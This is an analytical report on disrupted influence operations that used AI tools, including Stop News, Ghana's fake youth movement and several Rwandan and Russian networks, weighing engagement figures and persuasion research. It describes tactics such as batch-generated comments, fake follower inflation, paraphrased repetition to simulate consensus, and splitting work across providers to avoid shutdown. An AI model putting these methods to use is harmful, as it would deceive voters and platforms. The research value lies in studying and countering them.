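The YouTube videos averaged 5,100 views, but the counts varied widely. The most popular video accounted for about 15 percent of the total, and without it the average falls to about 4,400. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had re-shared the videos or that media outlets had cited them. The main Newstop Africa account on X had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets.

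These numbers are much larger than the operation's 2024 following, but OpenAI lowered the rating in the same report that published them. It saw no sign that the videos had spread into new communities. A view count does not show where the viewers were or how long they watched, so an operation aimed at French speakers in Africa could have collected many of its views elsewhere.

The Stop News operators' switch to several companies' tools is also relevant to OpenAI's argument about A2Z. By 2025 they were using ChatGPT for scripts and another service for video, so no single provider could shut down the whole process. OpenAI could still block them from using its models and warn other companies, but it could not identify the company that most needed the warning.

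### Ghana's invented youth movement

Meta's work had led OpenAI to the Stop News operators. In the Ghana case, OpenAI passed information to Meta before the country's presidential election in December 2024. OpenAI disrupted the Ghana operation in November, too late for its October report.

OpenAI reported in February 2025 that the ChatGPT accounts generated comments and long articles in English. They supported Vice-President Mahamudu Bawumia and criticized his opponent, the former president John Mahama. Bawumia lost the election.

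OpenAI told Meta about what turned out to be a small part of the activity. Meta's *Fourth Quarter Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes the rest. The operation centered on Empowering Ghana, a fictitious youth movement with a website and accounts on X, YouTube, TikTok and Meta's platforms. The operators wrote about the movement as invented journalists and activists, some with AI-generated profile pictures, and used fake accounts to comment on its posts and make it seem to have local support. Meta removed 42 Facebook accounts, one Page and 33 Instagram accounts before the vote. It had disabled many of the fake accounts automatically before it began investigating.

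At first sight, people seemed to be interested in Empowering Ghana. Its posts showed 30 to 32 comments each, far more than any post OpenAI had traced to the Rwandan network. But the Ghanaian operators had been generating comments in sets of 30. Subtracting one set from the total gives the number that probably came from real people:

- 30 comments − 30 generated = 0
- 32 comments − 30 generated = 2

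At most about 6 percent of the comments under a post were therefore likely to be authentic. Subtracting 30 assumes that the operators posted every comment in a set. If they left some out, a few more of the visible comments could have been real. If they also wrote comments without ChatGPT, even the remaining two could have been fake. OpenAI could subtract the 30 because it had seen the requests, but someone looking only at the public page would have had no reason to.

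Meta also found that about 38,000 accounts followed the Facebook Page and about 880,000 followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. That is more than 400 times the combined following of Stop News on the same two platforms. But the vast majority of the Instagram followers were outside Ghana, which suggested to Meta that the operators had used fake engagement to make the movement look popular.

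Some of these followers could be Ghanaians living abroad, but most are unlikely to be, because real users hardly reacted to the operation's material. Meta did not publish the share of followers in each country, so there is no way to estimate how many potential voters were among them.

The operators had also spent about $10,200 on advertising, mostly in US dollars. Meta found links to DigitSol, a marketing firm from the United Arab Emirates with an office in Ghana, but did not name a client. The operation's support for Bawumia does not show that his campaign paid for it or knew about it.

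## What low engagement shows about impact

The fake youth movement in Ghana looked popular because its operators had written most of the comments. Most of the operations in the October 2024 report lacked even the appearance of popularity. The table lists OpenAI's Breakout Scale ratings for the eight non-cyber cases, from the widest spread to the narrowest.

| Case | Rating in October 2024 | Main evidence |
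|---|---|---|
| Russian "troll" hoax | Upper end of Category 3 | Posts about the fake message spread at least a thousand times further than the message itself |
| Stop News | Category 3 (later lowered to 2) | Apparent partnerships with local organizations |
| A2Z | Top end of Category 2 | Some replies from real people on X and Facebook |
| STORM-2035 | Low end of Category 2 | Several platforms, but few or no reactions and no sign that people shared the articles |
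| Bet Bot | Category 2 | Some real people on X apparently answered its direct messages |
| Rwandan election content | Potentially Category 2 | Hashtags that sometimes entered the national trends |
| Corrupt Comment | Category 1 | Most accounts had no followers, and their posts got no replies |
| Tort Report | Category 1 | The posts it targeted stayed online |

A higher rating does not always mean a bigger audience. STORM-2035 and Corrupt Comment both drew almost no reaction, but STORM-2035 rates higher because it used more platforms. Bet Bot operated only on X but got a 2 because a few people seem to have talked to it. These people often doubted the gambling links or replied that they did not bet online. Bet Bot's tiny follower counts were also inflated, since each fake account typically followed between six and a dozen of the others.

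### Why a hoax about AI spread furthest

The account behind the hoax used OpenAI's models at first. In mid-June 2024, it picked arguments with other X users about fantasy games, motorcycles and whether the Earth is flat, mostly using comments it had asked a model to make argumentative. During one of these arguments, it posted the fake error message, which contained an instruction in Russian to argue for the Trump administration in English. The message also contained invalid code and the wrong name for OpenAI's model.

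The summary line at the top of the web version, OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024), attributes the message to AI. This contradicts the case study below it, so the summary line is best ignored when citing that version.

The original post would have looked like another failure from its five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes in the screenshot OpenAI cited. It spread because other people posted about it on X, LinkedIn and Reddit. An investigator who counted reactions only on the operation's own posts would have missed nearly all of its reach. Journalists also asked about it, and at least one outlet debunked it. OpenAI thought uncritical coverage could have pushed it into Category 4.

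OpenAI suggested that the hoax appealed to a belief that Russian trolls are human and sometimes laughably inept. This is plausible but untested. The joke also fit in a screenshot that people could share with their own followers, so the hoaxer did not need an existing audience.

The other operators lacked this kind of help. In May 2024, Nimmo told reporters that AI could increase output and improve translations but did not solve the main problem of getting material in front of people in a credible way, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*. A model could have written the fake error message just as easily as a person, so the case is poor evidence that human writing spreads better than AI writing.

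### Posts, views, reactions and changed minds

Four quantities are easy to confuse: how many posts an operation made, how many people saw them, how many reacted, and how many changed their minds or behavior. OpenAI had reasonable evidence on posts and reactions, little on views, and none on changed minds or behavior. It did note that Stop News got few or no views.

Posts that each get little engagement can still get a fair number of views in total. Suppose a network posts 5,000 comments and X shows each one 20 times, for 100,000 views. If one view in 500 leads to a like, reply or share, the network gets 200 reactions, and at least 4,800 of its comments get none. These rates are invented, and some of the views would come from the same people or from the network's own accounts. Still, a lack of engagement on most comments is better evidence that none went viral than that nobody saw them.

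Changes in behavior are even harder to measure. *Maps Without Destinations* (Langlois-Berthelot and Janin, 2026) defines the effect of an operation as the difference between what people did and what they would probably have done without it. Measuring that in Rwanda would require a comparable group of voters who had not seen the posts. Even then, Kagame won almost unanimously, so there were almost no more votes the posts could have gained him.

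### Flooding does not need likes

An operation meant to bury criticism, or to look like many people, can succeed even if its posts get no likes. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative propaganda*, the Clemson team's study of a Russian propaganda site, that material meant to flood a conversation does not even have to be credible.

The useful measure for such an operation is its share of the conversation. OpenAI looked at this for Corrupt Comment and found that Russian replies from people unconnected to the network usually outnumbered its English ones, so it had not drowned out the discussion. The Rwandan evidence is less reassuring, since the network posted 44 percent of the early #RwandaClassified tweets. Some of those tweets may have been hard to find, because X can sort search results by popularity, but OpenAI's counts of likes do not show whether the network drowned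 out other people's tweets.

*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental evidence on simulated support. The researchers tested a method much like the Rwandan "theme and variations". They took copied messages from two American disinformation campaigns, one about a stolen election in 2020 and one about elites exploiting the Covid-19 pandemic, and had ChatGPT reword them. They then divided 1,200 American adults into three groups. One saw reworded messages, another saw identical copies, and a control group saw neither kind of repetition. In the first two groups, seven of every ten posts repeated the campaign's message.

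People who saw the reworded messages estimated public agreement with the campaign's broad claim to be 1.7 points higher than the control group did (95 percent confidence interval, 0.2 to 3.2). Identical copies produced no significant increase, but the difference between the effects of reworded and identical messages was not significant either. Neither kind of message significantly changed what participants as a whole believed on any of three measures. In an exploratory analysis, reworded messages raised belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats.

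A flood of posts might therefore change people's idea of what others think without changing their own views, and likes would not reflect this. The effect was small even though the feed was far more repetitive than most people would ever see. But participants saw the posts in a single sitting and may already have made up their minds about the two famous controversies. Repetition over weeks might have a larger effect.

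The objection has a limit, because flooding a platform with comments works only if people see them. So if the network did help the Rwandan hashtags trend, that matters more than how many likes its comments got.

### Operations that build relationships

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, accepts the Breakout Scale for operations that seek virality but argues that it works badly for those that do not need wide exposure. It cites an April 2025 report by Anthropic about an influence-for-hire service that used the company's Claude models to help run fake personas that promoted political narratives for its clients. Anthropic expected such operations to become more common and called for additional frameworks "centered around relationship building and community integration".

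The weakness follows from the scale's definitions. A fake persona could spend a year earning the trust of one Facebook group and still be in Category 1, unless an investigator could trace some concrete action to it. In his essay for the collection by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022), Nimmo suggests that partisan Facebook pages with thousands of followers might belong in Category 1 because they are not winning converts. But a page can also persuade its existing supporters to vote. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin cite a 2012 study of 61 million Facebook users by Robert Bond and others, which found that messages about voting affected whether people voted, particularly when the messages involved friends.

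Two of OpenAI's cases fit the scale poorly. One successful complaint from Tort Report could have gotten a video removed without anyone liking or sharing anything. Bet Bot was trying to attract gamblers, and a handful might have brought in enough money to cover the whole campaign. OpenAI partly allowed for this by checking whether Tort Report's targets were still online and by raising Bet Bot's rating because of private conversations.

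Nimmo defends the scale by saying he designed it for a narrower job, helping investigators decide which of several newly found operations to deal with first. They can keep watching a Category 1 or 2 operation while they work out who is behind it, but a Category 5 or 6 operation needs urgent action. Overreacting is also a danger, because publicity can help an obscure operation spread.

Speed and checkable data matter for that job. The scale uses evidence that is "observable, replicable, verifiable", according to Brookings, and available as soon as a post appears. Measuring trust inside a private group would require reading its messages or interviewing its members, which outside researchers can rarely do.

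The alternatives are not much more precise. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares six frameworks and finds that only the Breakout Scale and EU DisinfoLab's own Impact-Risk Index give clear instructions for measuring impact. EU DisinfoLab was judging its own product, but it also acknowledged that all six involve some speculation about cause and effect.

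The scale is a quick way to compare how far operations have spread, but a Category 1 rating is weak evidence that an operation built on personal trust is harmless.

### OpenAI as judge of its own models

OpenAI has a commercial interest in finding that people who misuse its models achieve little. It also chooses which cases to publish, and it can only report on operations it has caught.

Published cases include only operations that were caught, and it is hard to know which way this biases the results. Careful operators may be both more effective and harder to catch, which would make the published cases understate the impact of influence operations. But an operation that goes viral attracts journalists and researchers, so the most visible successes should be among the easiest to find.

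OpenAI's sample did not include DC Weekly, the site in the Clemson team's study. It posed as an American news outlet, and from September 2023 it used AI to rewrite other outlets' articles. One article contained a stray note naming OpenAI's GPT-3 as the model. The site helped spread a false story that President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated the story on social media. Amplification by politicians meets the definition of Category 5.

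Wack and colleagues describe the rewritten articles as mainly a backdrop that made the site look like a real newsroom, while the operators carefully crafted the false stories. The case is therefore not a viral success for AI writing. But engagement can still mislead, because an article that nobody shares may help a visitor believe the invented story next to it.

The best protection against OpenAI's bias is that others can check its work, as VIGINUM did with Stop News. The lower rating that followed was in the company's interest, but OpenAI had to admit it had misread the evidence.

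Nimmo both invented the scale and co-wrote the report, which raises a related concern about bias. He could not have designed the scale to flatter OpenAI, because he published it in 2020, when he worked at Graphika and ChatGPT did not exist. But he still had to interpret it, and another analyst using the same published definitions might well have discounted the trending hashtags and put the Rwandan network in Category 1.

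### What persuasion experiments measure

Several experiments have found that AI-written political material changes minds once people read it, which may seem inconsistent with the unliked posts OpenAI reported.

Wack and colleagues examined 22,889 DC Weekly articles from April to November 2023. Before 20 September, the site mostly copied stories from outlets such as RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with small edits. After it started using AI, its daily output was 2.4 times that of its busier earlier months. The researchers used those months as the baseline because production had dropped in the two months before the switch, and comparing with those would have exaggerated the gain. They could not rule out that the operators made other changes at the same time.

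They then surveyed 880 American adults using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Participants rated their agreement with an article's main argument on a five-point scale. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement compared with a baseline, with no significant difference between the periods. Readers also found the site about equally credible in both cases. AI had let the operators publish more without making the articles noticeably less persuasive.

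*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports a large British experiment that compared reading with conversation. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a model instructed to change their minds. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o shifted opinions by 2.94 percentage points more than reading a fixed message it had written, or 41 percent more, which implies a shift of about 7 points from reading and about 10 from conversation. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the conversations' effect remained.

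The Rwandan accounts and Stop News produced fixed messages. A2Z came closer to conversation, but its exchanges with real people were short, and some people argued back. Participants in an experiment have agreed to take part and usually finish the task, while strangers on X can scroll past a message.

The two kinds of evidence do not conflict, because an operation's total effect on opinion depends on both how many people read its material and how much the average reader changes. The experiments measure the change per reader, while engagement gives a rough indication of the number of readers. Even a text that moves its readers by 7 points has little total effect if few people read it.

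A change of opinion also doesn't reliably lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who talked to a persuasive AI about a real petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who had discussed a neutral topic with an AI. But the effects on support for a petition were uncorrelated with the effects on signing it. The researchers also cautioned that it might be hard to get people to engage with an AI in this way outside a paid survey.

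Langlois-Berthelot and Janin cite a 2018 analysis by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman that included 49 field experiments. Its best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising in American general elections had, on average, close to no effect on people's choice of candidate. A network of accounts with 20 followers each is unlikely to do better than professional campaigns that do reach voters. The analysis is weaker evidence about issues on which people have no firm opinion, or about countries without competitive elections.

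### Later operations that reached more people

Low engagement remained common after October 2024, but there were exceptions. In February 2025 OpenAI described a Chinese operator that had placed articles critical of the United States in mainstream Latin American media. Uncritical coverage in mainstream media defines Category 4. Publication gave the articles access to those outlets' readers, but it doesn't show how many people read them. A paid placement is also weaker evidence of appeal than an article an editor chose.

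A year later, OpenAI reported on Rybar, a Russian pro-war outlet best known for its Telegram channel. One post had about 150,000 views, more than twice as many as the most popular Stop News video. Rybar had a large following, so most of those views may have come from readers who already shared its opinions. If so, the post reached a large audience without spreading beyond its community.

The clearest break with the earlier pattern was the Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI put in Category 5 in 2026.

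The Latin American articles and the Rybar post had access to established audiences, which most of the 2024 networks lacked. This fits Nimmo's view that distribution is the hard part. Low engagement in the past is therefore only limited evidence that an operation will keep failing, since a newspaper or a popular channel can give it an audience at any time. Nimmo warned in 2024, as KQED reported, that operations can fail for years and then "suddenly break out if nobody's looking for them".
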